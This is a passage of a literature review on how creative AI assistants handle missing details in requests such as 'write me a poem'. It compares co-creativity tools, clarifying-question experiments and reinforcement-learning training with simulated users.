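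Ram and colleagues describe systems that draw out preferences users hadn't thought of, and they count this as steering. For example, if an assistant asks a user whether her poem should be about her childhood, she may well choose that subject because of the question.

### Suggestions for someone already at work

*Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity* (Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos, 2014) counts software as a co-creator only if both it and the person contribute proactively, though not necessarily equally. This excludes spell-checkers, as well as generators that a person controls only by choosing settings beforehand or editing the result afterwards. By this standard, Ruth's request isn't co-creation, even if she changes a line of the poem, so findings about co-creation don't automatically apply to her.

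Sentient Sketchbook is a tool for designing strategy-game maps. While the designer places bases, resources and obstacles on a grid, the program shows up to twelve alternative maps at the edge of the window. It makes them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the designer's current map and keeps the variants that score best. It generates half of the suggestions to improve properties such as the balance between players, and the other half to look different from the designer's map. The program never asks questions, and the designer can swap in a suggestion or ignore them all.

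Five games industry workers, all acquaintances of the researchers, tried the map-design tool for about a week. They used suggestions in 15 of 24 sessions. They mostly chose maps that improved a score, usually to fine-tune a nearly finished design. In 6 of the 22 cases where they used a suggestion, they chose a map that aimed to look different, and they tended to do so early. Users of the painting system *PaintCopilot* also preferred surprises early on. Suggestions didn't help designers who had planned the whole map before they started, and Yannakakis and colleagues think such people will never benefit from them.

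The designers also looked through each other's sessions and marked the steps that had changed the direction of the work. In the seven sessions on small maps, 4 of the 6 adopted suggestions were marked by at least two designers, compared with 24 of the other 128 steps. Six is a very small sample, and adopted suggestions may have stood out because they often change many squares at once. Still, one designer described being pushed away from their usual approach: "Suddenly the tool starts pushing you to places you didn't really consider."

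Liapis and Yannakakis rank four creative tools by how much the computer leads. In Iconoscope, a classroom game about drawing abstract ideas, the software offers alternatives only when a player asks. Sentient Sketchbook offers them without being asked. In Sentient World, the user marks land and water on a crude grid of nine squares, and the software returns several maps with more detail to choose from. The computer leads most in a spaceship design tool, which starts by showing eight ships of its own. After the user picks a favorite, the program adjusts its model of the user's taste and shows eight more.

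The spaceship tool would suit Jill because she could make progress without describing what she wants. The program also tracks visual properties that users often don't notice, such as balance and shape, so the ships that result from their own choices can surprise them.

### Autonomy, initiative and authority

A person can hand over one kind of control and keep the others. *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and divided control over creative work into three parts. Autonomy is the freedom to choose one's own creative actions. Initiative is the ability to contribute without being prompted, and authority is the power to make decisions and direct the process. Each can lie with the person, the AI, or somewhere in between.

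Ruth gives the assistant a lot of autonomy by letting it choose the poem's subject and form. She keeps the initiative, because the assistant writes nothing until she asks, and the authority, because she can send the poem back. A clarifying question would return some of the autonomy she had just given it.

Issak and colleagues applied the scheme to six systems, using published descriptions. They classified ChatGPT as sharing autonomy with the user but leaving initiative and authority entirely to the human. Only two systems shared authority, the virtual dance partner LuminAI and the marimba-playing robot Shimon. Both improvise, so there is no finished work for anyone to approve. The researchers chose the six partly because they already knew them, so the proportions don't describe creative software in general.

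*MOSAAIC* identifies two broad ways to adjust the balance of creative control between the user and the AI. The software can adapt to the person and the task, or the person can configure it. For example, an assistant could learn from a user's earlier requests that she prefers it to choose without asking, or it could give her a setting for that. *MOSAAIC* states that the right balance depends on the context, the task, and the user's preferences and expertise, but it doesn't explain how to find that balance in a given case.

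### Experiments with story-writing programs

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran three experiments on how people and programs divide the work of writing a story. The first two used GPT-J, a language model from 2021, and the third used a small version of Llama 2, from 2023. Both models write much worse than current assistants, so findings about the usefulness of their suggestions are outdated, though findings about how people want to divide the work may be less so.

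*Creative Wand* (Lin, Agarwal and Riedl, 2022) classifies messages between a person and a creative program by who starts the exchange, whether it concerns the next step or something already written, and whether it concerns the whole work or a detail. For example, when the program asks "What should the poem be about?", it starts an exchange about the next step that concerns the whole work.

Sixty people tested the scheme by trying to write ten-line stories that began with business, ended with sports and mentioned soccer. One group could set topics for stretches of the story. The other could edit single lines and freeze them so the program wouldn't overwrite them. Among those who reported reaching the sports ending, the topic group took 6.25 interactions on average and the line-editing group took 9.40. But most participants never reported reaching it, so the comparison is based on only about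 eight people in one group and five in the other. Roughly 30% of each group reported frustration while writing.

The program took almost no initiative in either condition, so the experiment is about how people like to give instructions. Reporting was optional during the task, and people reported too little, which is a problem for any assistant meant to learn from its users. But Lin and colleagues warn that asking for too much feedback could lengthen the session, demand more mental effort and annoy people.

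*Exploring the Design Space of Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity Systems* (Lin, Ehsan and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing whether people want software to take the lead. In the study, 185 people did the same story task with a full version of the program and one of six reduced versions, with 12 interactions in each. The full version followed instructions, suggested sentences and topics, and commented on the story. Across all the comparisons, about 60% of participants chose the full version on each of seven questions, including enjoyment, exploring ideas and the quality of the story.

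People missed being able to start exchanges themselves. When the reduced version allowed only exchanges that the program started, between 65% and 74% of people chose the full version, depending on the question. When the reduced version acted only on the user's instructions, between 41% and 56% chose the full version, with no significant preference either way, and fewer than half enjoyed the full version more.

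The safer conclusion from this comparison is that people would rather give up a weak program's ideas than their ability to steer it. The result doesn't establish that people have no use for an AI's initiative, because only 32 people made the comparison and the suggestions weren't good. To propose a sentence, the program picked a line at random and wrote something about business or sports. It also never acted unprompted, because users had to request its suggestions from a menu.

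Preferences also varied with experience. Depending on the question, 66% to 73% of people who regularly made things on a computer for pleasure chose the full version, compared with 54% to 63% of those who did so for work. The researchers found this difference significant.

### A program that learns which parts to write

Lin, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Following*, built a program meant to learn which parts of a story its user wanted it to handle. The user and the program worked on a story of about 100 words with a beginning, development, climax and conclusion. On its turn, the program could rewrite the first two parts, rewrite the last two, or write a short review. It didn't ask beforehand which the user wanted.

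The program scored the user's edits to determine when to act. Each new character earned 5 points, and moving to another part after making a change earned 100. If the total was at least 200 when the user left a text box, the program locked the text and took its turn.

Choosing what to do is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of pulls between trying them out and playing the one that has paid best. Here the machines are the three actions, and the payout is the user's approval. The program used a method called Thompson sampling:

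1. For each action, the program keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. They act as running totals of approval and disapproval, and together they define a probability distribution over how much the user is likely to approve of that action.
2. On its turn, the program draws one random value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest value.
3. The user marks the action as good or bad, and does the same for the new text. Good counts as 1 and bad as 0. The program combines the marks into a reward, giving the action a weight of 80% and the text 20%.
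4. The program adds the reward to that action's α, adds 1 minus the reward to its β, and returns to step 2 on its next turn.

Suppose the program rewrites the beginning. The user likes the new text but wanted to write that part herself, so she marks the action as bad and the text as good. The reward is 0.2, α becomes 1.2 and β becomes 1.8. The program's average estimate of her approval, α divided by the sum of α and β, falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If it then rewrites the ending and gets two good marks, the estimate for that action rises to about 0.67. The program is now more likely to choose the ending, but the random draws still let it try other actions in case its early estimates were wrong.

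Each of 39 participants took ten turns with this program and ten with a version that chose among the three actions at random. When asked which version had learned to collaborate with them, 69% named the learning version and 51% named the random one (they could name both). About 44% would rather recommend the learning version, 21% preferred to recommend the random one, and the rest had no preference. The researchers found no significant difference between the versions in how easy the collaboration was or how good the stories were.

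Half of the participants believed that a program acting at random was learning from them. Lin and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI's text build on their own opening and took this for learning. An assistant's users may likewise think it understood their wishes when it only wrote a fluent continuation. The learning version could also get stuck. One participant preferred the random version because the learning one had almost refused to work on the ending.

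The researchers told participants to concentrate on the first half and leave the rest to the AI, so the program was learning an assigned division of labor. The experiment didn't test whether it could discover what people wanted to delegate. Ten rounds of feedback would also be far too many for Ruth's one poem. The method makes more sense for an assistant that handles many requests from the same person and could gradually improve its estimate of *d*, the chance that she has delegated a particular choice.

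More recent work uses stronger models but often starts from a different situation. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compares a model that asks reflective questions, one that gives tips, one that refines people's ideas itself, an ordinary chatbot, and no AI. It also includes a second experiment on 640 people. The questions are meant to make people think, not to find out what the model should write. Participants also had their own ideas to refine, so none of them was in Ruth's position.

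### How 198 systems handle missing details

Ram and colleagues' review gives the widest view of what designers have built. They searched eleven human-computer interaction venues for papers published between January 2016 and August 2026 and found 1,352. They chose 375 to read in full based on their titles and abstracts. They then excluded 182 of those and added five papers they already knew, for a total of 198. To be included, a system had to help produce something open-ended, such as writing, code or a design, and respond to the user's goal.

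Two of the researchers listed mechanisms from a tenth of the papers. Both then coded the same 50 papers, discussed their differences and coded them again. They divided the remaining papers, so only one person coded each. The table gives the mechanisms they found for each kind of missing detail.

| What the design assumes | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user left the detail open | Fills in a default that the user can edit | A sound tool chooses the volume of a new sound |
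| | Turns the detail into a control | An animation tool adds sliders for things the prompt left open |
| | Guesses, then revises the guess as evidence arrives | A program updates its beliefs about a user from their computer activity |
| The user has an answer but hasn't given it | Proposes an interpretation to confirm or correct | A web automation tool checks an action it is unsure about |
| | Offers a small set of options | A teaching tool writes four dialogues and the instructor picks one |
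| | Accepts an example in place of a description | A camera tool learns from pictures the user supplies |
| | Asks targeted questions | An interface design tool asks until the instruction is clear |
| The user has no answer yet | Asks open-ended questions | A health chatbot helps turn a vague question into a self-experiment |
| | Proposes candidates | A research tool invents expert personas and the user keeps some |
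| | Builds new candidates on the user's choices | A drawing canvas generates images from the path of a sketch |

Ram and colleagues give no counts for the three kinds of missing detail, but they report that details users left open or hadn't yet decided make up a large part of the collection. For all three kinds, most systems show the user something and wait for a reaction. The researchers attribute this partly to how easy generative models make it to produce something to look at.

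They think designers rely on this too much. Omar already knows he wants a sonnet, and showing him four sample poems is a roundabout way to find that out, especially if none of them is a sonnet. The review can't settle which mechanism works best, because it only records what designers built and assumed. Drafts were more common than questions in the designs it covers, but designers may have just built what the models made easy.

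The mechanisms also differ in who shapes the user's intent. When a system checks its interpretation with the user, the intent remains the user's. When it offers candidates to choose from, the intent comes partly from the user and partly from the system. When it fills in a default, it decides something the user never specified, sometimes without the user noticing. Across the collection, the user and the system most often shape the intent together.

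Almost all of the systems treat a tentative wish as a firm one. If Jill says "maybe something about the sea?", they would take the sea as an instruction. Most also use one mechanism throughout. Ram and colleagues propose that a system should change its approach as the user's wishes develop. It could show Jill very different drafts while she is undecided, give her ways to adjust the tone once she has a direction, and check details with her when she knows what she wants.

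### Control and ownership

Many people who write or draw worry that if the software makes the choices, they will lose control of the work or it will no longer feel like their own. Some evidence supports the worry about control. Issak and colleagues cite research in which game designers got frustrated when an AI overrode their intentions, and a study of story writers in which experts preferred to lead and use the AI as an assistant. They also cite work suggesting that novices benefit when the AI gives more direction. In the 2023 story experiment, participants often favored whichever version was easier to control. One participant praised the full version because "it listens to feedback and doesn't just write what it wants".

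These people had come to make something, or had a task with set goals, and they objected when the software ignored their decisions. Ruth hasn't made a decision about herons that the assistant could override. The evidence is therefore a good reason to respect users' stated choices, but a much weaker reason to make users state more. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025), which covers 62 papers, likewise recommends proactive help that fits the context and doesn't undermine the user's autonomy.

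Ownership is harder to assess, and none of the three story experiments measured it directly. Ram and colleagues raise the opposite of the usual concern, which is that after repeated suggestions, people may come to believe the software's idea was their own. They call this an induced intent and note that few systems record who contributed what. This hardly matters for a poem that Ruth reads on the train, but it could matter to someone who gives their spouse a card and later can't remember whether the tender line about the canal boat was theirs.

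Researchers usually answer concerns about control by saying that the user can change whatever the software has chosen. In *MOSAAIC*'s terms, an editable default gives the AI some autonomy but leaves authority with the person. *Incipit* (2026), a tool for literary writing, applies this to the plan of a work as well as its text. The model contributes options and structure to a shared blueprint, and the writer can accept, edit, replace or reject them. A participant in the 2024 experiment, where users could undo the program's changes, valued this control: "I was in control of the final text to accept changes or not".

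Yannakakis and colleagues respond to a related objection, that someone who picks from a computer's suggestions is choosing and not creating. They argue that choosing between alternatives is a large part of any creative work, and that in Sentient Sketchbook the designer's edits shape the next suggestions. The second point is weaker when an AI writes a whole poem from a four-word instruction. Ruth can fairly say that she chose to keep the poem, but it would be an exaggeration to say that she wrote it, and she probably doesn't want to claim that.

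Editable defaults give users control only if they realize there was a choice. Someone who receives rhyming couplets may not think to ask for free verse. The assistant can solve this by stating its assumption, such as "I've made it rhyme." But even a short poem contains far more decisions than anyone would want to read about, so the assistant has to mention only the few the user is most likely to want to change. For Omar's poem, the form is an obvious one to mention, as is anything the assistant assumed about his friend.

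## Experiments in which an assistant questions people first

In some experiments, people answer questions before they see a result, which reverses the order in most of Ram and colleagues' systems. Only some of these experiments involve creative work. The evidence on poems and personal letters comes mainly from one doctoral dissertation.

### Three questions before a one-page document

For *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (2024), Tix built a website that used a language model to write short documents. Users could request any document, and the model always asked three questions about it. The site then wrote one version from the request alone and another from the request and the answers.

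In a pilot, eight people used the site with GPT-3.5 while Tix watched. They rated each version out of 5 for usefulness, quality and closeness to what they had hoped for. The two versions got nearly identical ratings across 14 pairs of documents. The scale partly explains this, since several people said they preferred the version based on their answers but gave both the same score. But the other version also had an advantage, since it often contained ideas people hadn't thought of. The version based on their answers followed those answers rigidly and sometimes repeated their own words. People also saw little point in being asked for details they could fill in later, such as the name of their organization.

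So asking users questions first can make the result somewhat less surprising to them, even when they have answers to give. In response, Tix redesigned the site with new instructions for the model to ask questions that would make users think, and to add original ideas when it used their answers.

In the full study, 65 people produced 71 documents between April and June 2024. The site picked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini at random for each one. All three are old models that write much worse than current assistants. Most requests were practical, such as a memo on Canada and the law of the sea. Some were personal, including an email to a friend after a 20-year silence and another to a friend starting treatment for a chronic disease. The creative ones included a poem about nature being holier than a church, a version of "Bohemian Rhapsody" about failing exams, and a divorce letter to a cat. Tix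 broke the results down by model, gender, age and experience, but not by type of document, so they don't show whether questions helped more with practical requests or creative ones.

Users saw the two versions side by side without being told which was which. They preferred the version based on their answers in 41 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in 5. When asked which was more useful as it stood, they chose the answer-based version in 40 cases and the other in 22, with 9 ties. Tix reports both leads as statistically significant, with *p* values of 0.028 and 0.016. These values match a one-sided test, which checks only for a lead by the answer-based version. The more usual two-sided test gives roughly 0.07 and 0.04, so the evidence is weaker than the reported values suggest.

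Users could then revise each version with up to three more instructions. They did so for 36 of the pairs and compared the results again. They preferred the version based on their answers 18 times and the other version 13 times, and the votes on usefulness were 13 to 12. Neither difference was significant. The smaller sample is one reason, but the leads also shrank, especially on usefulness.

This is the study's closest comparison between asking questions and letting the user correct a draft. It suggests that a few corrections can recover much of the benefit of asking questions, although the people who chose to revise may have differed from those who didn't. Regular users of AI, who were presumably more used to giving corrections, at first slightly preferred the version based on their answers, but strongly preferred the other version after revising. Tix didn't test this for significance because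 the groups were small.

With GPT-4, the overall preference for the version based on answers remained after revision (*p* = 0.048). Tix suspects that GPT-4 used the answers better, since users found the questions from all three models thought-provoking. Current models should use answers better still, but they also make better guesses without them, so it's hard to say which way the age of the models biases the result.

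The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the version written without answers. Everyone answered the questions before seeing either document, and 49 of the 65 users said answering made them think about their request in new ways. Someone who has just explained what a poem should convey may resent a version that ignores the explanation, even one they would have liked if nobody had asked. One user complained that a document "does not take adequate note of the answers". Also, only the version based on answers came with an instruction to include creative, original insights, which may explain some of its advantage.

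Most users liked the process. In the closing survey, 55 of 65 said they would answer questions if doing so led to better results, and 42 felt the AI was more engaged with their problem because it asked. Thirty-nine disagreed that the questions were annoying, while the other 26 were neutral or agreed. The survey did not include users who left early. Users abandoned 14 of the 89 requested documents before finishing the study, and some of these users may have liked the questions least.

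### Feeling understood and checking less

Tix studied whether questions improve the result, while Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how they affect the way people read it. Zheng and colleagues recruited 180 people and had an assistant question half of them. Each participant worked through three of six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

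Each scenario contained three smaller decisions, and each decision combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the participant could prefer to fit it themselves or pay someone else to do it. Participants pressed a button to send a request that the researchers had written. In the questioned group, the assistant then asked about two of the three preferences, offering two options each time, and followed the answers. It chose the third preference at random. In the other group, it chose all three at random.

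Each participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan that allowed this but needed a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The scenario's requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could catch the error by checking the recommendation against them.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
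|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the recommendation unchanged, out of 100 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Recommendations for which people requested a change to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |
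| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant but small to moderate. The drop in review time was 0.54 standard deviations, the drop in evaluation time was 0.42, and the overall rise in acceptance was 0.38. General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

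When the assistant asked questions first, acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for sound recommendations and 13 for faulty ones. So the questioned group was more willing to accept both kinds, but not clearly worse at telling them apart. Participants who weren't questioned named the planted error in 38% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 30% for those who were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

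Which decision the error concerned made a clearer difference. When the assistant had asked about that decision, questioned participants accepted 60% of faulty recommendations and named the error in 23% of cases. When the error concerned the other decision, they accepted 43% and named the error in 37%. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Discussing a topic may make people feel that it is settled, in line with grounding theory, or people may skim a paragraph that matches the preference they just gave. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questioned participants had both the conversation and the better-fitting text.

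The fall in requests for changes suggests that the questions improved the fit. Yet the two groups rated the recommendations about equally useful, with no significant difference between 5.6 out of 7 with questions and 5.4 without. Some of the extra satisfaction may therefore have come from feeling heard. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a similar result in a study of voice search, where people had a better experience when the system asked for clarification, even if its performance didn't improve. Omar may well enjoy being asked about his friend, which is a real benefit, but his enjoyment isn't evidence that the sonnet is better.

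The findings about errors apply to only some creative work. Ruth's poem for a train journey contains no facts, such as a delivery date, so she can read it quickly and keep it without missing an error. Omar's poem does include facts. If the assistant asks whether he wants it to be funny or solemn and then writes a funny one, he may be so pleased with the tone that he doesn't notice it names the wrong bakery as the one his friend is retiring from. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts of an answer that they have asked the user about, which would make sense here too.

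### Good questions, bad questions and tired users

Zheng and colleagues generated three candidate questions for each decision, had two researchers rate them and kept the best, partly because earlier research had found that bad questions put people off. One study they cite, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), was a large experiment with people using a search engine. High-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Low-quality and even middling questions did harm, and the researchers conclude that people may be better off with no questions than with ones like these.

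*Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues), a companion experiment with 89 people, indicates the size of the effect. In one task, people looked for information about the city of Bellevue, Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant, while a bad one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Average satisfaction was 3.33 out of 5 without questions, 3.00 when the system showed only bad questions, and 3.65 when it showed only good ones. When the system showed a question with every search, the gain disappeared, and satisfaction averaged 3.32 even in the sessions that included good questions. The paper doesn't mark these differences as statistically significant.

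The researchers counted a question as good if it was well written, helped with the task and clarified what the user intended. By that standard, "What should the poem be about?" is a good question for Omar but a bad one for Ruth, however well it is worded, because she has no intention about the subject to clarify. With creative requests, then, nobody can judge a question from its wording alone.

For similar reasons, some advice from search research could mislead an assistant that writes poems. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions work better than generic ones, which probably holds for Omar too. It also found that short, ambiguous queries benefit most from clarification. "Write me a poem" is short, but Ruth isn't looking for something in particular, as people who type short search queries usually are.

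People may tolerate more questions than expected. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users looking for a product were willing to answer between 11 and 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. But between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. If people make that many mistakes about a specific product, an assistant should be cautious about treating Jill's answer as final when she has just begun to think about the tone of her poem.

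### Questions for people with an idea of their own

An assistant can also ask questions to help people think, as in *Partnering with Generative AI*. In its main experiment, 486 people in the United Kingdom invented new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. In two conditions, people first came up with an idea alone. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the idea in one condition. In the other, it offered facts and analogies to prompt alternatives, and asked questions to help the person develop the idea they chose. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the results.

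People whose ideas the model rewrote ended up with ideas 0.55 standard deviations better than those of people working without AI, and people it questioned ended up with ideas 0.36 better. The planned tests compared each group with the people working alone, so they don't establish that rewriting beat questioning. In direct comparisons, questioning led to more varied ideas than rewriting (by 0.76 standard deviations) and a stronger sense of ownership (0.57), but it also felt like considerably more work (0.86). The researchers examined 20 conversations from each AI condition and found that 90% of the people in the rewriting condition had accepted the model's text without developing it further.

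Whether this is good or bad depends on why the person is using the assistant. Someone developing an invention may gladly do extra work for an idea that feels like their own. Ruth doesn't claim the poem as her own, so she would gain little from the extra work. But the variety of ideas could matter to her if she wants a poem unlike everyone else's.

None of this directly compares asking before a draft with asking after it. *Ask Before or After?*, a 2026 paper by Jung and colleagues, addresses the timing of questions in generative AI. Zheng and colleagues cite it for the finding that clarifying questions can increase people's trust and confidence but can also require more mental effort.

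### Why assigned tasks can't measure delegation

Zheng and colleagues' participants didn't actually need a lock, so they had no real choice to delegate. The researchers told them to use their own preferences, and they had to pick one of two options for each question. Someone who didn't care who fitted the lock still had to choose, and the assistant then treated the choice as a preference. A third option, "you decide", would have let the researchers measure how many people wanted to leave the choice to the assistant.

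Tix's study is closer to real use. People brought their own requests, and most of those in the pilot took some trouble to save their documents. They answered questions in their own words, so they could have written "whatever you think is best", but Tix doesn't report how many did. The pilot's instructions also told people to think in detail about what they wanted before typing a request. That is reasonable for a study of follow-up questions, but someone like Ruth would have to behave like Omar to follow the instructions.

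Laboratory studies probably also underestimate the burden of a question. Zheng and colleagues paid each participant £3 for a session that typically took 17 minutes, and promised a little more for careful answers. Answering questions was part of the job, and only 17% of the questioned participants agreed that it took extra effort. Nobody pays Ruth to answer, and a question delays the poem she wants to read. Participants also weren't looking forward to a surprise that a question could spoil. For the rule about when to ask, these experiments give some idea of how much an answer helps a person who has one. They probably make *c*, the burden of a question, look too low, and they don't measure *s*, the loss to a user who wanted the assistant to choose, or *d*, the chance that a user wants that.

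A better experiment would recruit people who already want a poem, a card or a picture for their own purposes. Before the assistant replied, participants would privately record which features they had a preference about, which they were unsure about, and which they wanted the assistant to choose. The assistant would then ask some of them a question that included "you decide" as an answer, and give the others a draft straight away. Both groups could revise the work, and the researchers would count all the time each person spent on it, so that the time for a quick draft included any corrections it needed.

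Even with this design, asking people about their wishes could lead them to form new ones. Asking Ruth whether she cares about the subject of her poem would start her thinking about subjects. The researchers could check for this by not asking a random half of the participants about their wishes and seeing whether that half chose "you decide" more often.

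## Tests and training with simulated users

Researchers often have a language model play the user, because recruiting people who want a poem for their own purposes is slow, and training an assistant takes far more conversations than any experiment with people could supply. M R and colleagues used about 150,000 conversations to train two versions of their assistant.

### The deletion recipe

Most of these studies create their tasks in a similar way. Researchers start with a complete request, or with a finished work and a full description of it, then delete some details and give the assistant the rest. The simulated user answers the assistant's questions from the complete version. The assistant then does the work, and the researchers score how much of the deleted material it recovered. In training, this score is also the reward, so the assistant learns to ask the kinds of questions that led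 to high scores.

The recipe gives an open-ended task a correct answer, which such tasks normally lack. Researchers know what is missing because they removed it, and they can choose how much to remove.

The deletions should also resemble what people leave out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* based its deletions on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent. It compared 203 first queries with the final versions the researchers reached after seeing an answer. In 176 cases the final query contained something new, most often a limit on scope, such as a place or period. A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from complete research questions. This is more realistic than deleting details at random, but the researchers may have decided on some of these details only after seeing an answer, as Jill would.

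### Learning to ask about pictures

M R and colleagues applied the recipe to requests for pictures. They started with long descriptions that people had written of photographs, and turned each one into a task:

1. A language model splits the description into atomic details, each stating one fact. It gives each detail a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the picture would change if that detail were different. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a text includes the detail.
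2. A program draws a number from 1 to 15 and hides that many details. Details with higher weights are more likely to be hidden.
3. A language model rewrites the remaining details as a request of one to three sentences, without hinting at the hidden ones.
4. The assistant reads the request and questions the simulated user.
5. The assistant writes a full description of the picture, and another language model checks it for the hidden details.

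One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including the horse and buggy on the sign.

The assistant is Qwen3-8B, a small language model, working from three prompts. The "ask" prompt tells it to ask one short question about whatever is still unclear and would matter most to the user. The "decide" prompt tells it to answer yes or no on whether to ask another question. The "compose" prompt tells it to write the description, keep everything the user said, and fill in the most likely choice for any important detail left unspecified.

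The simulated user must answer only what the assistant asks and give one detail at a time. If a question is too general, the user tells the assistant to ask about one specific thing. If the full description doesn't contain the answer, the user says it has no preference.

The score is called recovered utility:

$$R = \frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here *k* is the number of hidden details, *w*<sub>1</sub> is the weight of the first one, and *f*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the assistant's description includes it and 0 if it doesn't. The other details work the same way. The score is therefore the weight of the details the assistant included, as a share of the total weight of all the hidden details.

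Suppose the program hides only three details of the caution sign picture: the horse and buggy (weight 0.9), the blue sky (0.7) and a tree (0.5). If the assistant's description includes the first two but no tree, the recovered utility is 1.6 / 2.1, or about 0.76. For training, the researchers counted all details equally, which gives 2/3, or about 0.67. Both versions of the score ranked the assistants and test conditions in the same order.

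The assistant learned through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what earns a high reward. In each round, it attempted eight requests 32 times each, and the program compared each attempt's score with the average for that request. If the average for the caution sign was 0.5, the attempt that scored 0.67 was 0.17 above it, so the update made that attempt's questions and description more likely. In training, the assistant could ask exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, so it practiced choosing questions but not deciding whether to ask.

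The researchers also trained a second version with impatient users. If an assistant can ask up to *B* questions, the chance that an impatient user stops after *b* questions or fewer is (*b*/*B*)<sup>1.5</sup>. With a limit of three questions, 19% of users would stop after the first, 35% would stop after the second, and 46% would answer all three.

On 78 new pictures, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when a patient user answered one question per hidden detail. The version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%, and the version trained with impatient users recovered 76.4%. Without questions, all three recovered between 13% and 19%, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. Even when the test users were impatient, the version trained with impatient users recovered less (65.9%) than the one trained with patient users (69.1%).

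When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking, they generally asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. M R and colleagues describe this as asking too little. That description fits if the user wants every hidden detail recovered, but a user who had left some of those details to the assistant might have been glad it stopped.

### Seventy-six people matching photographs

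M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Each person had three sessions with the untrained model and three with the version trained on patient users. In each session, participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for a picture like it, and answered the assistant's questions. They could stop at any time, up to a limit of 15 questions, and the program then generated one picture.

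The researchers measured similarity by having a model convert texts and pictures into lists of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. The gains in the table are relative to the participant's first prompt.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |
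| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained assistant got better matches with fewer questions, and both differences were statistically significant. The gains in similarity were small in absolute terms, partly because participants' first prompts were already detailed. Their median length was 74 words, much longer than an open request like "write me a poem".

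The time saving came from people stopping sooner. When sessions had the same number of questions, the estimated difference in time was two seconds, far smaller than its margin of error. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. But the longer questions may also have tired them, and participants didn't rate their effort or satisfaction.

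Both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them or they reached the limit, so the study compared which questions they asked, not how well they judged whether to ask. The trained assistant tended to ask what the background or foreground should include, while the untrained one more often asked questions like "What color are the lanterns?" A broad question is easy for someone who is looking at the photograph. It would also suit Omar, but Jill would probably find it harder than the lantern question because she has no picture in mind to describe.

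### Guesses on display, hidden expertise and a charge for length

Three other projects use simulated users with goals of their own, but they differ in what they hide and reward.

In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built assistants that show their assumptions to the user. Each assistant keeps a belief graph, a diagram of the things that might appear in the picture, their features and how they relate. For a request about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the cuisine is American and a 35% chance that there is a fork. Users can correct the graph directly or answer questions.

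One assistant chose questions with a formula that favored important and uncertain features. A second gave the graph to a language model, which chose the questions. A third used only the conversation and some principles for asking good questions, and it did best on nearly every measure. On a set of 30 artistic scenes, it scored 0.955 after 15 turns for how well the picture matched the full description, compared with 0.353 for a picture made without questions.

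The graph may still be useful as a display of the AI's assumptions, since a user can correct the cuisine and ignore the fork. Ruth could ignore all of it, although seeing the plan might spoil the surprise. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 88% thought a graph of the things in the picture could help them, and 91% thought the same of clarifying questions. They were rating proposed features, so the survey doesn't show how they would feel about actually being asked 15 questions.

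Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used professional writing tasks from 25 fields. They gave the assistant the goal and the background facts but hid the procedure and the required format. The assistant could ask five questions. Each question earned a reward of 1 if answering it drew on any hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document. The documents met 65% of the requirements on a checklist when the trained model asked the questions, compared with 50% when the same model asked them before training. In 30 side-by-side comparisons, human raters preferred the trained model's questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini by 62% to 20%, and the resulting outlines by 50% to 22%.

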